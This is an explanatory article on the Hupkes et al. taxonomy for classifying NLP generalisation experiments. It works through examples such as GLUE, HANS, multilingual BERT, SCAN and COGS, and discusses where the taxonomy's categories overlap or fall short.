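# The Hupkes et al. taxonomy of generalisation experiments: its five axes, its evaluation cards and its limits

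## What is the taxonomy, and what problem was it made to solve?

The Hupkes et al. taxonomy is a scheme for describing tests of generalisation in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer models of human language. Generalisation means a model's success on data that differ from its training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) proposed the scheme in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, when researchers were running many such tests but agreed on little about them. One team would train a model on short sentences and test it on long ones, another would invent a small artificial language, and both would report on "generalisation". The taxonomy gives such experiments a common description. Each of its five axes is a question about the experiment, with a short list of permitted answers called values.

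### Training data, test data and the random split

A language-processing model learns from examples. For a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, each example pairs an input x (the text of a review) with the correct output y ("positive" or "negative"). Developers fit the model to one set of examples, the training data, and then measure its performance on another, the test data. They use separate sets because a model could score perfectly on the training data just by memorising it.

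What a test score is worth depends on how the two bodies of data relate, and the notion of a data distribution makes that relation precise. A data distribution p(x, y) is the set of probabilities with which inputs and correct outputs occur together. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each input occurs, which reflects the films people write about, the length of their reviews and the slang they use. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of each output for a given input, which in effect describes the task. Nobody can write these probabilities down for real text, so researchers reason about them from what they know about how the data was collected.

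For decades the standard way to obtain test data was a random split. A researcher might collect 10,000 reviews, shuffle them, train on 9,000 and test on the other 1,000. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., and a test on them is an i.i.d. test. In an out-of-distribution test, the distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), differs between the training and test data. For example, a researcher might train on film reviews and test on reviews of kitchen appliances. The vocabulary changes, and the same word may express a different opinion. "Unpredictable" can be praise in a review of a thriller but is unlikely to be praise in a review of an oven.

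An i.i.d. test measures a modest kind of generalisation, because the model has not seen the 1,000 test reviews before. The dispute is over how far the result applies to other kinds of data.

### Pretraining, finetuning and prompting

The film-review model above has a single training stage. Modern language models usually have at least two, so "the training data" is ambiguous.

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large, general collection of text, using a task that needs no human labels. BERT, a 2018 Google model, was trained to fill gaps in sentences. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language* explains that the method hides 15% of the words at random and has the model predict them from the rest. In finetuning, developers train the same model further on narrower data, such as labelled reviews. In testing, the last stage, the evaluator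 compares the model's outputs with the correct ones while its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

Prompting skips the finetuning stage. The evaluator states the task in ordinary words and the pretrained model continues the text, with no change to its parameters. This is called zero-shot testing if the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot testing if it contains a handful.

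An experiment can therefore involve three data distributions, one each for pretraining, finetuning and testing, any two of which may differ. Splitting the finetuning data at random removes the difference between finetuning and testing, but it does not determine how the test data relate to the pretraining text.

### Why researchers came to doubt random splits

Scores on random or otherwise fixed splits rose for a long time. Hupkes and colleagues cite the Penn Treebank, English text with its grammatical structure marked by hand. Programs that recover this structure scored above 80% at the end of the 1990s and up to 96% by 2020. Perplexity on the same text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, fell from well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 in 2020.

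The best-known rise in scores came on GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks that includes judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the suite and reported baseline averages between 58.9 and 70.0 out of 100. A year later, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put the best model average at 83.9 and estimated human performance at 87.1. The human estimate was deliberately conservative, because the crowdworkers had practised on 20 examples per task, while BERT had trained on up to 393,000. By early July 2019 the leading model had reached 88.4, above the human estimate. Baidu's ERNIE reached 90.1 that December, according to *Baidu's Pre-training Model ERNIE Achieves New NLP Benchmark Record* (Synced, 2019).

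Hupkes and colleagues give a shorter timeline, with scores passing 90 less than a year after GLUE's release, but this is true only for individual tasks. BERT scored 94.9 on film-review sentiment, where the best baseline already had 90.4 at launch, but it averaged 80.5 across GLUE. Average scores took about twenty months to pass 90.

Models also outscored people on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, which appeared in May 2019 with harder tasks. The AI Index (2021) reported a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, against 89.8 for people.

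Models did much worse on other tests from the same years. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested sixteen published models that answer questions about a paragraph, after a program added one distracting sentence to each paragraph. The sentence did not change the correct answer or mislead human readers. The models' average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, dropped from 75% to 36%. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found a similar weakness with HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules of thumb give the wrong answer.

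Besides its nine tasks, GLUE has a diagnostic set of about 1,100 hand-made examples, each tagged with the linguistic phenomenon it tests, such as double negation. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, reported that models reached only 0.42 on this set, where 0 is uninformed guessing and people scored 0.80. Yet that same summer, the GLUE average overtook the human estimate. The diagnostic scores need some care, because GLUE's designers chose the examples for being interesting and did not expect the results to reflect performance in everyday use. The human score is also based on just six NLP researchers and 50 sentence pairs.

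A difference between training and test data does not always hurt performance much. In GLUE's largest task, one test section comes from the same genres as the training data and another comes from different genres, so the suite is not purely i.i.d. BERT scored 86.7 on the first section and 85.9 on the second.

The results of Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, are harder to set aside, because their test data contained no traps. For seven NLP tasks they compared scores on random splits with scores on fresh samples from similar sources: articles from a different news outlet, for instance, or tweets from the day after the training tweets. They measured what share of a guesser's error a model removes,

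r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

where p_s is the model's score and p_b is the score of random guessing. On all seven tasks the random split gave the rosier result. The widest gap came on a task where the model must detect whether somebody has swapped two neighbouring words. BERT removed about 80% of the guesser's error on the random split and 45% on the new samples. If guessing is right half the time, that is the difference between 90% and roughly 72% correct.

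Random splits could also lead researchers to choose the program that does worse on new text. A program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on scored 0.962 on random splits, and 0.952 after the researchers removed one of its components. On the new sample, the full program scored 0.927 and the reduced one scored 0.930.

Deliberately hard splits gave more accurate estimates of model performance, but the estimates were still off. Søgaard and colleagues tested models only on sentences longer than any in the training data, and by their count this still overestimated performance on five of the seven tasks.

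Researchers had good reason to look beyond the random split, but they hadn't agreed on what should replace it. In the five years before the taxonomy, over 1,200 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, mentioned generalisation in their title or abstract. Hupkes and colleagues found that researchers were pursuing different questions by different methods, testing models on new genres, new dialects, new combinations of known words, longer inputs or reworded tasks. A model might pass one of these tests and fail another, and researchers had no common vocabulary for describing how the tests differed. The taxonomy was made to provide one.

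### The paper and the project

Dieuwke Hupkes, of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, wrote the paper with 19 co-authors from universities and companies in several countries. They posted the first preprint on 6 October 2022 and revised it later that month and in January 2023. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), on 19 October 2023. The fourth and last preprint version followed on 12 January 2024. The versions differ in places, including the number of classified experiments, which is more than 700 in the journal article but 619 in the last preprint. Figures from the review should therefore be cited with their version.

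The article was the first result of GenBench, a project led by Hupkes that aims to make thorough generalisation testing normal practice in NLP. The project runs workshops and has a website with a searchable list of the classified papers, interactive charts and a generator for evaluation cards. These cards are small tables in which authors mark where their experiments fall on the five axes.

### The five axes and their values

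The first two axes cover why researchers ran an experiment and what kind of generalisation it tests. The other three describe the shift, which is the difference between the experiment's data distributions.

| Axis | Value | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation**: why run the experiment? | Practical | To learn where a model is usable, or to improve it |
| | Cognitive | To compare the model with people, or to learn about human language by way of the model |
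| | Intrinsic | To learn whether the model has mastered the task in the intended way |
| | Fairness and inclusivity | To learn whether the model works fairly for different groups, including speakers of languages with little data |
| **Generalisation type**: what should the model cope with? | Compositional | New combinations of known parts, with the correct output for each |
| | Structural | New grammatical or word forms, whatever they mean |
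| | Across tasks | A different task, such as answering questions after learning to predict words |
| | Across languages | A different language |
| | Across domains | A different kind of text, such as tweets after news, or text from another period |
| | Robustness | Data without the accidental patterns that made the training examples easy |
| **Shift type**: what changes in the distribution? | Covariate | p(x) changes and p(y\|x) stays the same |
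| | Label | p(y\|x) changes and p(x) stays the same; many other authors call this concept shift |
| | Full | Both change |
| | Assumed | The authors take a shift for granted without checking it or citing grounds for it |
| | Multiple | The experiment has more than one shift |
| **Shift source**: how did the difference come about? | Naturally occurring | Two existing bodies of text already differ |
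| | Partitioned natural | A researcher divides existing text along a chosen line, such as sentence length |
| | Generated shift | One side is existing text; somebody made the other for the purpose |
| | Fully generated | All the data are made to order, for example from templates |
| **Shift locus**: between which stages does it fall? | Train–test | Between training and test data, in the classic one-stage setup |
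| | Finetune train–test | Between finetuning and test data, for a model with earlier pretraining |
| | Pretrain–train | Between pretraining and finetuning data, with an i.i.d. test at the end |
| | Pretrain–test | Between pretraining and test data, usually with no finetuning |
| | Multiple loci | Between pretraining and finetuning data, and again between finetuning and test data |

A few terms differ between the paper and the GenBench website, where multiple shifts are called "double shift" and partitioned natural data is called "natural data splits".

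Hupkes and colleagues call the axes nominal, meaning that the values on each axis are categories with no order, like blood groups. A pretrain–test experiment does not rank above a train–test one, and values can't be added or averaged across the five axes. The paper describes full shift as the most extreme of the three formal shifts, but the label doesn't measure the distance between the data distributions. Two experiments can share all five values and differ enormously in difficulty.

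The values also describe experiments, not models. In Jia and Liang's experiment with distracting sentences, the motivation is intrinsic because the aim was to reward real understanding, and the type is robustness. The shift is covariate because the paragraphs change while the correct answers do not. Its source is a generated shift because a program wrote the added sentences, and its locus is train–test. These labels would be the same if the sixteen models had kept their score of 75%.

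## Why was the experiment run, and what was it meant to test?

A reader can often classify an experiment on the three data-related axes from the paper's methods section. Motivation and generalisation type depend more on what the researchers wanted to know, so two teams could run the same test on the same model and justifiably label it differently on both axes.

### The four motives

Hupkes and colleagues illustrate the practical motive with a 2018 study by Michel and Neubig, who took translation systems trained on carefully edited text and tested them on noisy posts from an internet platform. Anyone planning to put such a system on a public website needs to know how much worse it does on that kind of writing.

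The cognitive motive takes two forms. Some researchers compare models with people, who learn language from far less text and easily recombine concepts they already know. Others study what makes a network generalise in a particular way in order to form hypotheses about the human mind, rather than to improve the network. Human performance isn't always the right target. Hupkes and colleagues point out that people generalise poorly across languages, and that programs already identify the language of a text better than people do.

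Researchers with an intrinsic motive assume a model that has learned a task in the intended way can also do it in settings that differ from training. They disagree about which settings count. Some expect the model to handle new combinations of known words, some expect it to handle many different tasks, and some only expect it to do equally well on a second dataset for the same task.

The fairness and inclusivity motive covers whether a model performs equally well across groups and languages and whether it repeats prejudices from its training data.

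### One failure under four motives

The HANS test shows how much the motive matters. Its subject is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The usual training data for this task is MNLI, the largest of the GLUE tasks, with 392,702 training pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were relying on three rules of thumb:

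| Rule of thumb | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis built from the premise's words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

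HANS uses ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. Half of the 30,000 pairs are true implications, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 50%. BERT, finetuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test data. On HANS it was almost always right when the correct answer was "yes", but it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the rule, when the correct answer was "no".

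A company that wants to check whether one contract clause follows from another therefore has reason not to rely on the model yet. To fix the problem, McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS. It then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score stayed at 84%. But when they left certain kinds of sentence out of the extra data, BERT handled some of them and scored 0% on others.

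A cognitive scientist would look at how well people do on the same sentences. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about as accurate on "no" pairs (77%) as on "yes" pairs (75%), so they probably weren't following the same rules of thumb as BERT. People do misread a few of these constructions. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some say that Jerry played the violin. A researcher in the other cognitive branch might ask whether a network that makes this error helps explain why people make it.

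Under an intrinsic motive, the failure means that BERT's 84% on MNLI did not measure inference. BERT scored 0% on pairs whose sentences differ only in that the subject and object are swapped, although other tests had shown that it learns the grammar needed to tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the training data. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs support the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so a model gains little by learning a better rule.

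A low HANS score is not direct evidence about fairness, because the sentences come from templates about doctors and lawyers and don't represent any particular group of speakers. At MNLI's rate of counterexamples, a training set of 4,000 pairs in a less-resourced language would contain about three. A researcher with a fairness motive could test whether models for such languages rely on the rules even more heavily, but would have to collect new data.

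### Whose motive counts

Hupkes and colleagues label an experiment's motive according to what its authors say it is. This means the labeller doesn't have to guess, and other people can check the label against the text. HANS probably counts as "intrinsic", since its authors conclude that such datasets help to determine "whether models are learning what they are intended to learn".

That label leaves out the comparison with people and the attempted repair. Hupkes and colleagues accept such omissions. They describe the four motives as closely intertwined and say that a single study may often support conclusions under all of them, but they still look for one main motive because it affects both an experiment's design and what its results imply. The instructions for contributors to the GenBench database also require one motive per experiment, even if a paper seems to have two. A paper could be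 assigned more than one motive only if it contained several experiments run for different reasons, and the project had not yet come across such a paper.

Choosing a single motive makes the literature easy to count, but someone searching the database for comparisons between models and people could miss HANS. The rule also depends on how candidly researchers state their motives. A team may mention human learning in its introduction because that is customary, then spend the paper trying to raise a benchmark score. In their review, Hupkes and colleagues found mismatches between stated motives and actual designs.

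### Does efficiency belong under fairness?

Hupkes and colleagues include efficiency, or how much data and computation a model needs for training, in their discussion of fairness and inclusivity. They reason that a model that generalises well should learn from fewer examples, which would make it more useful for languages and groups with little data, more affordable for laboratories with small budgets, and less harmful to the environment. They add that efficiency studies can equally have practical or cognitive motives.

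The connection is real for a team with a few thousand labelled sentences in an under-resourced language. It is a weak general rule for sorting experiments, because efficiency is something researchers measure, not their reason for measuring it. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, mention the computation and carbon emissions involved in retraining language models, yet Hupkes and colleagues cite their study as an example of practical research. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) includes an experiment on a small part of MNLI, an English dataset. "Low-resource" there refers to the amount of training data.

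Efficiency probably doesn't always go with good generalisation either. Among MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise, the word-overlap rule gives the right answer 89% of the time. A model that quickly learns this rule would look efficient on a random split and then fail on HANS.

The taxonomy doesn't need a separate category for efficiency because the rule about stated motives already covers it. If the authors say they want to help speakers of under-resourced languages, the motive is fairness. If they say they want to cut a company's computing bill, the motive is practical.

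### Generalisation across tasks

Two of the six generalisation types, compositional and structural, come largely from the study of human language. The other four are robustness and generalisation across tasks, across languages and across domains.

Researchers have tested generalisation across tasks in several ways. Early work trained one model on several tasks to see whether learning one helped with another, and GLUE was originally meant for tests of this kind. With pretraining and finetuning, researchers instead tested how well general knowledge of language carries over to a particular task. Prompting then removed the finetuning step. Researchers use the word "task" broadly, and some count the correct use of "any" and "ever" as a separate task within language modelling.

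The HANS paper contains a small cross-task comparison. BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence followed another, whereas three older models learned from MNLI alone. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI, and the others scored 77.3%, 72.4% and 67.0%. Pretraining on different tasks seems to have helped, but the four models also differ in architecture, and McCoy and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of pretraining and architecture in the HANS results. Training the same network with and without pretraining would be a cleaner test.

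BERT's results also show that a model can transfer well to a new task and still fail to generalise within it. BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words, then finetuned for inference. It beat other models on MNLI but still relied on the word-overlap rule. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers usually evaluate finetuned models on random splits, which would not reveal this failure.

Those results date from 2019. In a 2024 paper in GenBench's *The second workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP*, Kush Dubey examined a possible flaw in tests where a pretrained model must learn a task from very few examples. Benchmarks often publish their test texts without the answers, so a developer can give a model extra pretraining on those texts, which could inflate its score. Dubey adapted models to 25 classification tasks with 50 or 100 labelled examples each, and compared versions that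 had extra pretraining on the test texts with versions that had it on the same number of separate texts. Across BERT, GPT-2 and the newer Mistral 7B, Dubey found no evidence that using the test texts inflated the scores.

By 2025 researchers could skip task-specific training. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on MNLI and HANS with zero or five worked examples, whereas McCoy and colleagues had needed several hundred thousand training pairs.

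### Generalisation across languages

In the usual cross-lingual experiment, researchers train a model on labelled examples in one language and test it in another. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, did this with a version of BERT that Google had pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The pretraining data did not label each text's language, and no part of the training was designed to make the model treat translations alike. They finetuned the model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in one language, then tested it in others.

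A model finetuned on Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although it had never seen a labelled word in Hindi's Devanagari script. A model finetuned on English reached 87% on Bulgarian but only 49% on Japanese.

Shared vocabulary could explain the successes, since names and numbers often look alike in different languages. Pires and colleagues checked this on a second task, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations in 16 languages. The ordinary English BERT depended heavily on shared word fragments, and its F1 score was close to zero when the script changed. Multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even for pairs of languages with almost no fragments in common. In experiments with Spanish, Hindi and Russian, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, that shared vocabulary played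 a negligible role and that the depth of the network mattered much more.

Pires and colleagues suggest that word order explains the poor Japanese result, because English puts the verb before the object and Japanese puts it after. Their averages only partly support this. Models finetuned on verb-before-object languages scored 81.6% on other verb-before-object languages and 66.5% on object-before-verb languages. But models finetuned on object-before-verb languages scored about the same on other object-before-verb languages (64.2%) as on verb-before-object languages (64.0%). If a shared word order were enough to make transfer easy, the 64.2% score should have been much higher.

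Linguists often treat Urdu and Hindi as standard forms of one language written in different scripts, so the 91% figure is stronger evidence of generalisation across scripts than across languages. All of these percentages are for a 2019 model and do not indicate how well current systems handle Japanese.

### Generalisation across domains and periods

"Domain" has no precise definition. Hupkes and colleagues use it for collections of text that differ in topic or style, such as fiction, telephone calls, government documents and biomedical articles. They also count text from different periods as different domains. Differences in period matter for almost any language model in use, because people write to it after its training data ends.

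Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect of time by training two copies of the same language model, with 287 million parameters each. One learned only from documents written up to September 2017. The control copy learned from the same quantity of text, including documents from 2018 and 2019. Both then had to predict the same 24,000 test documents from those two years, none of which were in the training data. The control matters because some months have longer or harder documents, which alone could lower a model's score.

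| Test documents | Perplexity, control model | Perplexity, older data only | Increase | Share of control's training data from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (public collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Higher perplexity means worse prediction, so the model with older data did worse every time, and the gap widened the further a document lay from the end of that model's training period. The gaps were largest where the control model had the most recent text to learn from, and Lazaridou and colleagues give this as the reason for their size. The 16% is therefore not a general rate at which language models go out of date.

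Names and new topics caused much of the older model's difficulty. The researchers identified 287 words that had become much more common since the training period, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. On these words the older model's perplexity was about 110, five times its overall figure in the public news collection. On a word's first appearance in a document it was 695. On the second appearance it fell to 76 if the first was still within the span of text available to the model, because the model could copy the word. If the first appearance was too far back, perplexity was over 2,700.

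A bigger model did not solve the problem. In one comparison, a model trained on more recent text beat one that was 60% larger but had older data. Lazaridou and colleagues had some success making small updates to the model's parameters as it read the new documents. In the public news collection, this cut perplexity on the new words from 110 to 66, but overall perplexity only from 22.45 to 22.17. The models were of a size typical of 2021. The copying result is still useful for understanding temporal tests because it shows that a model can handle a word it did not learn in training if the word appears in the text it is given.

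### Robustness

Hupkes and colleagues associate robustness with unintended, hard-to-spot differences between data sets, which are often side effects of how the data was collected. HANS is a robustness test in this sense, because the people who wrote MNLI's sentence pairs did not intend to reward word overlap.

The failure on HANS is less uniform than the first results suggested. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar scores on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS pairs where the second sentence reuses the premise's words in a new order but does not follow from it. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how robust a type of model is.

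*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training still scores only 52% on HANS, when always answering "yes" would score 50%. On the three groups of "no" pairs, it scores between 1% and 10%. Among the corrective methods that kept accuracy on the "yes" pairs intact, the best reached 65% overall.

Scores on both kinds of HANS pair matter, because a method can raise one score by sharply lowering the other. Half of the pairs are true implications, so a correct model would answer "yes" to half of them. The finetuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* answered "yes" to 94.7%. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the text made the models answer "no" to about 87%.

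Newer models also have trouble if they learn the task from little data. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* reports that LLaMA and Qwen, two families of openly available models, got only 39% and 45% of the "no" pairs right after being finetuned on a small part of MNLI. A training method that uses a general principle of the task, stated in ordinary language, raised this to 48% and 50%, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

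This doesn't settle how large language models behave without such finetuning. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight of them, along with finetuned models, by removing the nouns from inference problems. Without its nouns, "The doctors visited the lawyer" means only that somebody visited somebody, so a system that still answers correctly must be using something other than the full meaning. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset of questions written specifically to defeat models.

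The models might have coped without the nouns because they had memorised MNLI, which has been online for years, or because MNLI contains clues that remain when the nouns are removed. The evidence favours the second explanation. Signs that a model had seen the test items in training did not predict how well it coped, whereas models kept more of their performance on items they could solve from the hypothesis alone. The researchers also wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its clues, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers also removed function words such as "the" and "not". The set of new items is small, and the paper does not settle whether models that reason at length before answering behave differently in general.

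The result also shows that a model can look robust because it relies on shortcuts. Here, shortcuts kept the score almost unchanged when the input was damaged, although a robustness test is supposed to expose them.

### Where the types overlap

Suppose a team trains a program to detect abusive posts, mostly on Standard American English, and tests it on posts in African-American English. This is a test across domains if the team treats the two varieties as different kinds of text, and a robustness test if it sees the shortage of African-American English as an accidental flaw in the training data. Hupkes and colleagues discuss dialect in their section on domains and groups under-represented in training data in their section on robustness. They cite a 2016 study of African-American English by Blodgett and colleagues as an example of both the fairness motive and generalisation across domains.

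The same test could also be run for different reasons. A company about to launch the program in a new city has a practical reason, and a civil rights group has a fairness reason. They might even want different numbers from it. If the program is correct on 90% of posts in Standard American English and 60% of posts in African-American English, and the latter make up 5% of all posts, its average accuracy is 88.5%. The company may be content with that average, but the civil rights group would want the accuracy for the worst-served group, which is 60%.

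Whether anyone intended the difference between the datasets helps to tell robustness from generalisation across domains, but the answer can change over time. Once one team has published a hidden flaw in a dataset, the next team to test for it knows what the difference is. Only the second team could call the difference planned, even if both teams use the same data.

The language and domain categories also overlap. Pires and colleagues finetuned multilingual BERT on Hindi and English separately, then tested it on posts that mix the two. It labelled 86.6% of words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari, but only 50.4% when it was in Latin letters, as is common online. Both languages were in the finetuning data, so the drop comes from the spelling. One labeller could reasonably file this under domain, because it concerns online style, and another under robustness. It therefore makes sense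 to search the GenBench database for work on informal Hindi under both, and under languages too.

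## How does compositional generalisation differ from structural generalisation?

Compositional and structural generalisation both concern new arrangements of familiar material. A compositional test checks whether the model gives a new arrangement its correct meaning, while a structural test checks only whether the model gets the grammar right.

Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as the ability to recombine known elements systematically, so that a new input built from them receives its correct output. In language, the input is a form, such as a sentence, and the output is its meaning or a stand-in for it, such as a translation or a logical formula. Testing this ability therefore requires separate input and output spaces, with a correct output for each input.

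Structural generalisation can be tested without a space of meanings, so it is easier to test in a language model, which only handles text. It has two branches. Syntactic generalisation covers new sentence structures, or new words in known structures. Morphological generalisation covers word forms such as plurals and past tenses.

### An example of each

SCAN is a small artificial language of commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Thrice" repeats an action three times, and "opposite left" means turning left two times before acting. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" therefore requires this output:

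`LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`

A model that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" has what it needs to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, the only correct output.

Subject-verb agreement is a standard syntactic test. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb has to match "dogs", although "donkey" is closer to it. The tester gives a language model this sentence and a copy with "plays", then checks which one the model gives a higher probability. A model can pass without linking the sentence to any scene.

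The best-known morphological test is the wug test, which the psychologist Jean Berko devised for children in 1958. A child sees a picture of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and completes the sentence "There are two ...". The child has never heard the word, so can't have memorised its plural. Researchers put similar questions to models that inflect words. These models map an input ("wug", plural) to an output ("wugs"), but both are word forms, so Hupkes and colleagues count the test as structural. They note that most of this research has used i.i.d. tests. It is also hard to establish that an invented word is new to a large language model, and "wug" itself almost certainly isn't, because it has been in linguistics textbooks for decades.

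### SCAN

Lake and Baroni tested whether neural networks could use a new verb as people do, since someone who learns what "to dax" means can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". They trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual choice for machine translation. They trained each one from scratch on SCAN alone and divided its 20,910 commands in several ways.

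| Test commands | Training commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | The other 80% | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions | Those needing up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | "Turn left" alone, and commands for all other actions | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | "Jump" alone, and commands for all other actions | 1.2% |

The last two rows show similar tests, but the training data differ in one respect. LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data include it in many contexts, whereas JUMP appears only in the answer to the one-word command. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed dozens of examples, while someone who knew the rule would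 need none.

Even the 90.3% is less reassuring than it looks. One network with a similar score handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake a person probably wouldn't make.

Lake and Baroni also ran a small translation experiment. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to a network's English–French training data 1,000 times, with the translation "je suis daxiste". They then tested the network on eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when the familiar word "tired" replaced "daxy".

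Baroni also co-wrote an early criticism of SCAN, *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018), which argued that the dataset does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The actions in a SCAN answer depend little on one another, so a simple model can score well without composing anything in an interesting way. The 1.2% score on "jump", on the other hand, may understate what networks can do, because it comes from 2017 networks that had seen only three other verbs behave like "jump". According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026), Patel and colleagues added more verbs to the training data in 2022, and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, then came close to a perfect score.

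### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020) used a larger fragment of English in *COGS*, where the model translates sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 the eating and x4 the cake. The asterisk stands for "the". The formula records that the hedgehog did the eating and that the cake was what it ate. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject. The test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog" makes it an object, and the required output is:

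`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of gap like this one, with 1,000 test sentences for each. An answer counts as correct only if the whole formula matches. Kim and Linzen trained three networks from scratch, and all scored between 96% and 99% on an i.i.d. test. On the 21 gaps, the Transformer and the standard recurrent network each got about a third of the formulas right, and the recurrent network that reads sentences in both directions got 16%.

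Eighteen of the gaps put a known word in a new position within a familiar sentence pattern, which Kim and Linzen call lexical generalisation. The other three need a new sentence pattern, which they call structural generalisation. In one of the three, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but describe subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest clauses or phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, while the training data go no deeper than two.

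The networks scored zero or nearly zero on all three. People also find deep nesting hard, but they can follow three to five levels, where the best network scored 3%. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better overall. A model that solved all eighteen lexical gaps and nothing else would score 86% on COGS, so the average alone is a poor measure of how well a model handles new sentence patterns.

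### Two meanings of "structural"

Under the taxonomy, all 21 gaps are compositional because the model has to output the right meaning. Kim and Linzen's "structural generalisation" is a hard kind of compositional generalisation.

| Test | Label in the COGS literature | Label in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the formula for "The baby liked the hedgehog" | Lexical | Compositional |
| Give the formula for "The cake on the table burned" | Structural | Compositional |
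| Choose between "Dogs on the donkey play" and "plays" | None | Structural (syntactic) |
| Give the plural of "wug" | None | Structural (morphological) |

Someone who searches the GenBench database for "structural" experiments may therefore miss COGS papers with that word in their titles. Some experiments are also hard to classify. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained models to output the grammatical structure of COGS sentences instead of their meaning. Accuracy on new sentence patterns stayed near zero. The experiment has a separate output space, as a compositional test should, but the output describes only form, so labellers could reasonably disagree about whether it is compositional or structural.

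The models failed on grammatical structure as well as on logical formulas, so the logical notation alone does not explain their difficulty.

### Are the new sentence patterns a fair test?

A low score is informative only if the training data gave the model a chance to learn what the test requires. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a formal definition of a fair task. Moisio and colleagues explain it with an imaginary learner that stores every step of combination it sees in a lookup table. The training data are fair if they fill in every entry the test will need. A new noun needs no new entry, because "the hedgehog" and "the baby" have the same logical form and can share one. "The cake on the table" has a different logical form, so if no subject in the training data has that form, the entry is missing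 and the test is unfair.

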